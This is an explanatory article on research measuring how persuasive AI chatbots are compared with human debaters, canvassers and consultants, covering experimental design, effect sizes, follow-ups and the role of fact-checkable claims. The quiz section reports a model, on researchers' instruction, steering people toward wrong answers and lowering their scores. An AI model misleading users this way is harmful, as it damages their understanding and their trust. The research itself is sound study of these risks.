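# How persuasive AI systems are compared with humans, and why users trust a machine that takes their side

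## How persuasion by a chatbot is measured

Widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude reply in ordinary language to whatever a user types, using large language models trained on very large amounts of text. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. Psychologists and political scientists have begun to measure how much these conversations change what people think or do. They have compared chatbots with expert human persuaders and used chatbots to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Most of these experiments share a basic design from survey research, and their results are hard to interpret without understanding it.

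The persuader is the person or AI trying to change a view, and the persuadee is the person whose view the researchers measure.

### The standard experiment

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, let them talk to a model instructed to change their mind, and then ask again. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a fairly complete version of this method in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited persuadees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, at about £12 an hour. Each persuadee first rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average was their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned them to a persuader or to a comparison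 group. Conversations took place by text and ran for two to ten turns, each consisting of a message from the persuadee and a reply. Persuadees could leave after the second turn, but the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards they filled in the same three scales. The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the results for a favourable comparison.

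Random assignment matters because people arrive with very different opinions. In an experiment with 1,500 participants reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the three groups began with average attitudes of 51.31, 49.57 and 49.26 on a 0 to 100 scale, differences small enough to be expected by chance. Random assignment also evens out unmeasured traits, such as stubbornness or mood, so if the gap is larger after the conversation, the conversation probably caused it.

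Studies include a comparison group because ratings can change without any persuasion. Someone who answers the same question twice in twenty minutes may think harder the second time, or move the slider carelessly. Talking to a machine might also shift an opinion even when the machine argues for nothing. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence users' views, included a control group partly because half of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and chatting alone could teach participants something about the subject. An active control group accounts for this effect by having a similar chat on a neutral topic, so both groups have chatted but only one has heard the argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used an active control. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the 164 people in the control group did not talk to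 an AI, so comparisons with them include any effect of chatting itself.

Strictly, a researcher could skip the first rating and compare the two groups at the end. The first rating is there for precision. Attitudes in *Toward Meaningful Transparency* had a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of about 25 points, and an effect of a few points is easily lost in that. Suppose each group has 500 members. With final ratings alone, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 3 points either way. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, and the analysis takes each person's starting point into account, the margin shrinks to about 2. In its simplest form the calculation fits this equation to the data:

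final rating = a + b × first rating + effect × (1 if treated, 0 if control) + error

The number in front of the last bracket is the estimate of persuasion. Published versions add terms for the issue under discussion and for people who took part several times.

Many studies add a follow-up, in which the researchers contact the same people weeks or months later and ask them the same questions again. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) waited one month. The 2026 follow-up came five to ten months after the conversations on policy. A follow-up shows whether the change lasted, and it also gives some evidence of whether the change was real in the first place.

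### One result, several numbers

In an invented experiment, a chatbot tries to weaken the belief that a city's new bus lanes have made its traffic worse. The treated group's average falls from 60 to 48 on the 0 to 100 scale. The control group, which chatted about cooking, falls from 60 to 58. At least four different numbers would accurately describe the result.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
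| Raw change in the treated group | 60 − 48 | 12 points |
| Effect compared with the control group | (60 − 48) − (60 − 58) | 10 pp |
| Relative fall in the treated group | 12 ÷ 60 | 20 percent |
| Effect in standard deviations, if one is 25 points | 10 ÷ 25 | 0.4 |

Here pp stands for percentage points, the difference between two values on a 0 to 100 scale. The 10 pp figure is the more trustworthy measure of persuasion, because two of the twelve points would have been lost anyway. The 20 percent figure is arithmetically correct, but it includes those two points and depends heavily on where people began. A group that falls from 30 to 24 and a group that falls from 90 to 72 have both lost 20 percent of their belief, although the first moved 6 points and the second moved 18.

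A newspaper could report the bus-lane experiment as "chatbot cuts belief by 20 percent" and another experiment as "chatbot shifts opinion by 12 points", and readers couldn't tell which chatbot did better. The second effect might be larger, or the 12 points might be a raw change measured without a control group.

Percentages are also confusing when they compare two effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 pp further than a 200-word message by the same model, and they also gave the gap as 41 percent. Both figures are correct, but the 41 percent is a share of the written message's effect, which was only about 7 pp. Studies also use different scales. *The AI's Poker Face* used ratings from 0 to 10, where a shift of one point corresponds to ten points on a 100-point scale.

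Some studies count how many people changed their position instead of averaging the change in points. For example, they may report the share who started on one side of the scale's midpoint and finished on the other. The average change isn't enough to calculate that share, because an average fall of 12 points might come from everyone moving a little or from a fifth of the group moving 60 points while the rest didn't move.

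### Attitudes, beliefs, trust and actions

The 0 to 100 scale can be used for different kinds of question. "The council should remove the bus lanes" measures an attitude to a policy. "The bus lanes have lengthened the average journey" measures a factual belief, which can be true or false. "I trust the assistant I just spoke to" measures trust in the chatbot. A study can also record an action, such as signing a petition against the lanes. These results can differ within one person, who might come away believing that journeys are no longer than before, still want the lanes gone because they took away parking, have a fairly good opinion of the chatbot, and not sign the petition.

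For this reason, careful studies measure the outcomes separately. Before and after the conversation, participants in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) rated their belief about the topic and their general trust in AI. Jones and colleagues used questions on science, logic and probability with known correct answers, and recorded whether people switched their answer after taking advice and how confident they were. Participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) chose a book and answered separate questions about their satisfaction with it and their experience of the task.

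Measuring actions is worth the extra trouble because people can move an attitude slider without giving anything up. In one of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each persuadee a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. They reported the result in percentage points of the bonus, so 1 pp meant one extra penny donated per person. These percentage points are not comparable to those used for attitude effects. The same paper also cites earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour were uncorrelated.

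### Who is speaking

These experiments measure trust in the speaker as an outcome, but trust is also one of the oldest explanations of why persuasion works. Psychologists use the term "source credibility", which consists mainly of expertise (whether the speaker knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell the truth), though many accounts add likeability. A speaker can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a buyer may find a car dealer knowledgeable and likeable but still doubt what he says about the price.

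In a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students short articles on four then-disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. They attributed each article to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted source for others. For the submarine article, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7 percent of the students rated trustworthy, and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3 percent rated trustworthy.

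Hovland and Weiss found that the students learned about as much from the articles under either kind of name. On a quiz about the facts in the articles, they got 84.0 percent right under trusted names and 81.5 percent under distrusted ones, a difference well within chance. But the trusted names were more persuasive. Under them, the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article's position exceeded the share in which it moved away by 23.0 percentage points, compared with 6.6 under distrusted names. These figures count cases, so they are not comparable with shifts measured in points on a scale.

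Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, until the two were almost level. Psychologists call the delayed rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered some of the content but less readily connected it with the source that had made them reject it. They also noted that, without a neutral source for comparison, they could not tell whether the trusted sources had increased agreement or the distrusted ones had reduced it.

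That gap matters when the source is a machine, because it is not obvious what a neutral source would be. Experimenters can keep the words the same and vary the source label (what they tell the persuadee about who is speaking), much as Hovland and Weiss did. They can also omit the label, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did. Jones and colleagues object that most studies expose people to an anonymous AI once, whereas real users return to the same service for months and form a view of it. They leave open which way this biases the results. Familiarity could make a chatbot more persuasive than the experiments suggest, or users could learn when to ignore it.

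### Standing weaknesses

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who took part, but it does not show whether other people would react the same way. Persuadees on Prolific are volunteers paid to read and type, and many of those in the 2026 experiments came back for several sessions. People who would never open a political chat for £12 an hour are missing from the data, and quotas for age or sex do not correct for their absence.

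Participants may also guess what a study is meant to show and answer accordingly to please the researchers, which is known as a demand effect. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for this by repeating five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and telling some of them, at random, what the researchers expected to find. The treatment effects stayed the same on average, even when the researchers paid people to confirm the hypothesis, although Mummolo and Peterson do not claim to have ruled out demand effects altogether. A blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), relays a less reassuring explanation, which is that respondents who hardly read the survey can't adjust their answers to please the researchers.

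Mummolo and Peterson's reassurance probably applies only in part to chatbot studies, because it rests partly on respondents seeing one version of a text and not easily working out the purpose. A participant who has spent a quarter of an hour with a partner arguing one side, and then sees the same three sliders again, can work out the purpose more easily and is plainly paying some attention. Outside records and outcomes that cost participants money give better protection against people saying what they think the researchers want to hear. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment in which most participants had grasped the general purpose, used official turnout data to identify the 28 percent who falsely claimed to have voted. The treatment effects were nearly the same among these people as among the truthful, so they did not seem to come from a readiness to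 give the approved answer. Late follow-ups also help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that a change still present after months is hard to attribute to politeness or inattention.

Asking the question twice may also bias the result in the opposite direction. People who have just answered 60 may feel some pressure to stay near it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs across six studies and found little or no distortion from repeated questions. More recently, however, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, cite substantially larger experiments in which effects were smaller when researchers measured the outcome more than once. If that holds for chatbot studies, some of their estimates are a little too low.

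Dropout can undo random assignment. If persuadees whom the chatbot irritates close the window before the second rating, the more agreeable ones remain and the effect looks larger than it is. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5 and 5.0 percent of matched persuadees gave no final answer, and in two of the four experiments the rate differed between groups. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore recalculated the main comparisons under extreme assumptions about who had left. In 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a simpler method and replaced each missing final rating with that person's first rating, as if the conversation had had no effect. In the bus-lane example, with 5 percent missing from both groups, this would lower the effect from 10 to 9.5 pp.

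Follow-ups lose far more people. In the 2026 follow-up, about 2,800 of some 4,000 persuadees answered the attitude questions again. If the missing three in ten had not changed at all, an apparent change of 10 percentage points would really be about 7. Of the 223 students who took part in some of Hovland and Weiss's study, only 61 were present all three times.

The last weakness, and the hardest to fix within a survey, is that participants might never have chosen to engage with the message outside the study. Hovland and Weiss called their students a "captive audience" and wanted someone to repeat the experiment where people choose what to read. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2025 about long political conversations with an AI. Their participants stayed for seven turns on average when two were enough to collect the fee, so they evidently didn't find the conversation a chore,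 but they had already joined a paid study. If a campaign offered the bus-lane chatbot to a whole city and one resident in fifty used it, an effect of 10 pp among those users would move the city's average by 0.2 pp.

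## AI against human persuaders

A ten-point shift in a paid survey is hard to judge without a comparison, and the obvious one is a person doing the same job. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made that comparison in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments were about ten British policy proposals, and the last was about donations to charity. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the policy conversations, the researchers told every model to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had changed attitudes most in earlier experiments.

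### The human opponents

The human persuaders came from four groups. Random laypeople were recruited through Prolific. Tournament winners were laypeople who had come through four rounds of a separate online persuasion contest. Elite debaters had competed at world championships. Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

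If the experts lost, it was probably not because they lacked effort or preparation. They could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. Each debater held about five practice conversations with real persuadees, which took roughly an hour and a half. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

The chat platform put human persuaders at a disadvantage. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Debaters therefore wrote each message from scratch, averaging 54 words after a 95-second pause, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second.

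That contrast also means the comparison was not fully blind. The persuadees saw no label identifying their partner as a human or an AI. Nobody asked them to guess, because most of them took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. But an essay that arrives within a second is a strong hint that an AI wrote it, so they could have guessed without being asked.

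| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 pp |

The human persuaders did change minds. Canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 pp compared with the control group, a little over half the AI's effect. Skill also helped. The AI's lead over world-championship debaters was much smaller than its lead over random volunteers, though still more than half as large. The order of the three skilled groups is less certain. The margin of error on the AI's lead over canvassers runs from 4.3 to 7.5 pp, a range that includes its estimated leads over the other two groups. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 pp.

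The human persuaders mostly did not try to compete with the AI on facts. In 71 percent of human conversations, the persuader reported relying less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening. The AI still led by 6.0 percentage points over these conversations, which were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This evidence is weaker than the main result because persuaders chose their own approach and described it themselves.

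### Looking for a human who could win

An average can hide a few exceptional people, and a campaign hiring a persuader cares more about the best candidate than the typical one. The best debater is hard to identify from the data because each debater held only about 18 conversations. With the spread and correlation from the previous section's example, an average over 18 conversations has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so several of the 56 debaters would appear to beat the AI by luck.

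Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated how much persuaders within each group differ after removing variation due to chance. The estimate for debaters was zero, so the researchers substituted a more cautious standard deviation of 0.7 pp, estimated from all the groups together. If that is right, about 95 percent of debaters lie within 1.4 pp of their group's average, and none comes near the AI. The researchers found no individual in any group who exceeded it. The estimate for debaters was zero because 18 conversations each were too few to show the differences between them, and a method that assumes a bell-shaped spread could miss a real outlier.

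The researchers also tried coaching the expert debaters. A tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. After coaching, the debaters trailed the AI by 4.1 pp, compared with 6.0 pp before. Coaching may explain the improvement, but the two figures come from different experiments, and only 43 debaters took part in the coached one, so the weaker or less keen may have dropped out. The coached debaters tied with the AI when the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and message length.

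### Money instead of opinions

Even if AI is more persuasive than debaters on policy questions, it may not raise more money, because its effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by an overlapping team, provides evidence for this from 17,950 responses on outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving to charity. AI conversations increased both. All eight strategies the team tested for influencing behaviour did better than the strategy that works best for attitudes.

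For their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose a cause that suited the human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They compared the canvassers with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After talking with a canvasser or Claude, typically for ten minutes, 2,547 people decided how much of their £1 bonus to donate. Another 341 had a conversation unrelated to the charity.

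Compared with that control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pp of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 pp. The difference was 14.7 pp (margin of error 11.3 to 18.1), or nearly 15 pence per person. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 pp higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average.

Persuadees also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, who were professional fundraisers. They gave these ratings afterwards, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that ratings of a partner's methods may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The AI also started with a strategy that earlier experiments had shown to work on similar people, while the canvassers relied on habits that had worked on other people in other settings.

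### What remained after some months

At the September 2026 follow-up, about ten months after the conversation in most cases, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Ten months later, the AI was still ahead of the human persuaders by 1.5 percentage points (margin of error 0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 among the same people at the start. It is fairly remarkable that a quarter of an hour of typing still had any effect, but the lasting effects of both persuaders were very small. The follow-up was not preregistered, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the original contests.

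Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations about four and a half months after the conversation, when the persuadees received a new £1 bonus and the same choice. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a margin of error from 2.2 pence behind to 5.0 pence ahead. This matters a great deal to a charity that hopes for regular givers, but hardly at all to one collecting on the spot, which already has the money.

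### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Policy questions have no answer key, so these contests cannot show whether the people being persuaded ended up better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. As they decided, a persuader argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or another participant, who earned money for succeeding.

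| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was better than human persuaders at steering people toward both right and wrong answers. People who faced a dishonest Claude scored about 15 percentage points lower than people who took the quiz alone, roughly twice the drop caused by a dishonest human. Claude's advantage over humans was largest on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question.

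A second experiment gave a weaker result. Quiz takers chose the answer DeepSeek v3 argued for 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued for wrong answers, 34.7 percent to 28.2 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues took the human persuaders from the first experiment and compared only the question types that both experiments shared, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human. DeepSeek also had very little room to do better when arguing for right answers, because quiz takers had chosen the right answer nearly 90 percent of the time when humans argued for it.

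The human persuaders in this study were a weak comparison. They wrote an average of 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, even though they were paid by results. Fourteen words is barely enough to name an answer and give one reason for it.

Schoenegger and colleagues also found that words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", were associated with successful persuasion. Claude used these words more than the humans did. This association may be specific to quizzes or to these models. In the later experiments with debaters, the AI used such words less than its human opponents and still won.

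### What the 64 percent counts

The most quoted number in this field is probably the 64 percent reported by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 Americans random sides in short, timed debates on topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent could also see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

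The 64 percent figure comes from comparing people who debated a version of GPT-4 that had their personal data with people who debated a human without such data. When one person from each group is paired, the two may end up agreeing equally with their opponents, which can easily happen on a five-point scale. Excluding those ties, the person who debated GPT-4 agreed more with their opponent in 64.4 percent of pairs. This is different from the share of people GPT-4 persuaded or the share of debates it won.

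The 64.4 percent figure comes from a statistical estimate, not a count of pairs. The odds of ending in greater agreement were 81.2 percent higher against GPT-4 with personal data than against a human. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4 percent. The uncertainty is wide, from 26.0 to 160.7 percent higher odds. Against GPT-4 without personal data, the odds were only 21.9 percent higher than against a human, equivalent to about 55 percent of pairs that did not tie, and that difference could easily be chance.

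GPT-4 with personal data beat human opponents, but whether the data helped is an open question. Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that it did, but reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). In a direct comparison, the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04).

Two features of the debates make the result harder to apply to ordinary conversation. First, participants had to argue for a side themselves, and in every condition except the one with the personalised GPT-4 they tended to finish more attached to that side than when they started. A good part of GPT-4's success may therefore have come from avoiding this effect. Second, the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. Even so,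 about three in four of the people who faced GPT-4 guessed that it was an AI, which suggests that many of the people being persuaded in the 2026 experiments could tell as well.

### Messages by political consultants

Political professionals also produce a great deal of persuasive writing that involves no conversation. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 18 messages of under 200 words from eight American political consultants and had GPT-4 write messages of about the same length. They showed 4,955 people either a consultant's message or one by GPT-4. The messages argued for or against a position on each of three heated issues.

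| The message argued that | GPT-4's lead over the consultants |
|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | 4.1 pp |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 pp |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 pp |
| US elections are not rigged | 0.9 pp (could be chance) |
| Deportations are not a good solution to illegal immigration | −0.1 pp (could be chance) |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics | 1.5 pp (could be chance) |

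GPT-4 won on the three right-leaning messages and roughly tied on the three left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, and the simplest explanation is that they wrote less convincingly for positions they rejected, even though their right-leaning messages were about as long as the others. Because they roughly matched GPT-4 when arguing for their own side, the result is less impressive for AI than simply saying it beat political consultants would suggest. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues add that consultants usually work in teams, over weeks, and more often on slogans or speeches than on short essays. There were also only three human messages for each position, so one weak message would strongly affect the comparison.

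### Why pooled studies show no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, into one estimate. It found AI ahead of humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.05 behind to 0.09 ahead. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point, or about 2 points at the top of the range. An older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), also found the two equally persuasive overall, but it covered AI communicators in general, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists.

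AI beats champion debaters but only ties with humans in the pooled evidence, even though that evidence includes the favourable results from the first quiz experiment and the GPT-4 debates. The 12 pooled results differ from one another far more than chance would explain, and the studies measured such different things that their average is a poor guide to any one kind of contest.

The age of the models partly explains the mixed results. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, before any of the experiments with debaters and canvassers, and five of the 12 comparisons used versions of GPT-3, a model family from 2020. But age can't fully explain the results, because nearly half of the participants in the pool came from a single study of political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a new model at the time. Results also varied for GPT-4 alone, which tied with amateur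 debaters when it had no personal data and beat professional consultants on half of their messages.

The format of the contest probably matters more. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the persuader couldn't respond to the reader. In 2025 a conversation with GPT-4o moved people further than a 200-word message by the same model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, thought it plausible that large models have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text can't bring out. Single-message studies also tend to hold both sides to a similar length. In the consultants study, researchers told GPT-4 to match the human average of 187 words. The GPT-4 in the timed debates was interactive but had to be brief. Some of the ties come from designs that kept the AI from writing more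 than a person would.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic statistically. None of the three made a clear difference when analysed alone, but together they appeared to explain most of the disagreement, with conversations well ahead of single messages and health topics ahead of politics. This is weak evidence, because the combined analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points and finds that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4. All the GPT-3 comparisons used single messages and all the Claude ones used conversations, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. The researchers caution that the combined analysis may fit noise.

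None of the studies offers much evidence on how the topic affects the results. In the timed debates, personalised GPT-4's lead over humans was no longer statistically significant on the issues where opinions were strongest, but each group of topics had few participants and the estimate for those issues was still well above zero. Quiz takers give up very little by changing an answer about trivia, so they may be easier to persuade, whether by a human or an AI.

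The quality of the human opponents only partly explains why the results differ. Weak opponents could exaggerate an AI's win, but they couldn't explain a tie. Nor did the AI consistently do better against less expert opponents. In 2024 *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* described the findings on written messages as mixed, because GPT-4 had beaten political consultants in one study while Claude 3 Opus had only matched laypeople in another. In the 2026 experiments, which used much the same design for each group, better human persuaders reduced the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it.

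On balance, the meta-analysis does not contradict the 2026 results, because it includes no contest in which a model of that generation talked at full length. It does count against the broader claim that AI is simply more persuasive than people. The evidence that AI is more persuasive than experts also comes largely from one group of researchers, as Hackenburg led both the consultants study and the contests with debaters and canvassers. A similar contest run by a separate team would be more informative than another large sample from the same platform.

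### How far the result reaches

All the contests described here took place in writing, between strangers, with little at stake. Each of those conditions may favour the machine.

An AI can write in a second what takes a person several minutes to type. That advantage would shrink in speech, because listeners can't take in an AI's words any faster than a person's. It is less clear whether humans would also gain from being seen and heard. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that rapport and personal standing could count for more in courtrooms or negotiations. But they also cite large studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared an AI with a human persuader who was physically present.

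Much everyday persuasion depends on an existing relationship, which the strangers in these experiments lacked. People get advice by text from friends and from their own doctor, and earlier research has found messages within such relationships unusually effective. An AI that is more persuasive than a stranger might therefore still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. The experiments also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, any of whom might do better than debaters trained to win over judges.

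The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants could lose at most £1 by giving in to a fundraiser and nothing by moving a slider, and none of them cast a vote or signed up for a monthly payment. People who resist persuasion more when more depends on the decision might do so equally against humans and machines. AI would then keep its lead, though both would persuade less. This is a guess, and the weak link between attitudes and behaviour in the petition and donation research is a reason not to rely on it.

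The follow-up gives another reason to think that typing handicaps human persuaders. Their effect on policy attitudes had vanished after some months, whereas earlier field experiments found that canvassers can shift political attitudes durably when they talk with people at length. The comparison is imperfect because the issues and methods differed. But the canvassers in the 2026 experiments may have been doing an unfamiliar job, in which case the AI outperformed them at typed persuasion rather than at their usual work of talking with people.

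## Why the number of claims matters

The human persuaders had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues think this explains most of the AI's lead. The AI has higher throughput, meaning it produces more text in a given time, so it can make more fact-checkable claims. These are statements specific enough to check against sources, whether or not they are true. In the bus-lane example, "buses on this road now carry 9,000 passengers a day" is a fact-checkable claim, and "better buses make a better city" is not. According to the hypothesis, the more fact-checkable claims people read, the further their views move.

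### An AI at human speed

In the second of their four experiments, the researchers tested this by limiting the AI. In 1,396 conversations, persuadees talked to a model that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote roughly as much as a debater. The delay was easy to program. Length was harder to control, because models told to write 51 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

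new target = (debater average − share of data collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

If a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. Replies ended up averaging 55 words, compared with 294 from the unlimited AI, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, with a margin of error from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 points ahead. Persuadees stayed for an average of 6.4 turns with the slower AI, compared with 6.5 with the unlimited AI, so the drop was not simply due to lost patience.

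Since assignment to the limited or unlimited AI was random, the limits almost certainly caused the loss. It is less certain that the missing claims caused it, because a shorter message also contains less explanation, and a pause of a minute and a half gives the persuadee time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to argue back.

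With the limits in place, persuadees' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5. The researchers conclude that the limits mainly reduced the information in the conversation. That is reasonable, but the drop in feeling understood isn't trivial, and people who were less convinced may have rated their partner lower on everything.

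The tie also doesn't quite fit the hypothesis. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The limited AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Either the debaters persuaded more with each claim, or a model instructed to supply information performs below its best when limited to 55 words.

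### Thirteen averages

The researchers also compared the number of claims with the amount of persuasion across 13 conditions in the first two experiments, including the groups of human persuaders and the versions of the AI. They plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 covers the same distance as going from 10 to 20. A straight line through the points accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions (R² = 0.89).

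A rough estimate from the figures already given is that each doubling of the number of claims went with about 1.7 pp of extra persuasion. The AI made 37 claims to the uncoached debaters' 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, and it led them by 6.0 pp. The effect of coaching fits this estimate quite well. Coached debaters made 54 percent more claims, which should be worth about 1 pp, and they did improve by 1.0 pp, although the margin of error (−0.5 to 2.5) includes zero.

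The R² of 0.89 measures how well the number of claims predicts average changes of view. Each average combines between 179 and 1,717 fact-checked conversations, which smooths away most of the variation between individuals. The number of claims one persuadee read would predict that person's change of view far less well.

Thirteen averages are also too few to separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of other things that vary with it. The unlimited AI made the most claims, but it also wrote the longest messages and replied fastest. The fit was equally close among the human persuaders alone (0.89), who all had to type. That would be good evidence with more groups, but the two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders, counting the debaters again after coaching. Four unrelated points would line up that closely by chance about one time in eighteen.

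Analyses of individual conversations offer some further support. When the researchers entered both claims and words into one model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, so length alone is probably not the cause. After adjusting for the number of claims and leaving out the limited AI, humans were 0.9 pp less persuasive than the AI, a difference well within chance. With the limited AI included, humans were 1.4 pp more persuasive, just short of statistical significance. Like the tie, this result is awkward for the claims explanation. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, and talkative, interested persuadees may both draw out more claims and be easier to persuade.

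### What made models more persuasive in 2025

The idea that claims matter came from an earlier and larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The smallest was a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest was probably xAI's Grok 3. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person it was trying to persuade, and compared how much each change increased persuasion.

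| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
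| Giving the model information about the persuadee | 0.4 pp |

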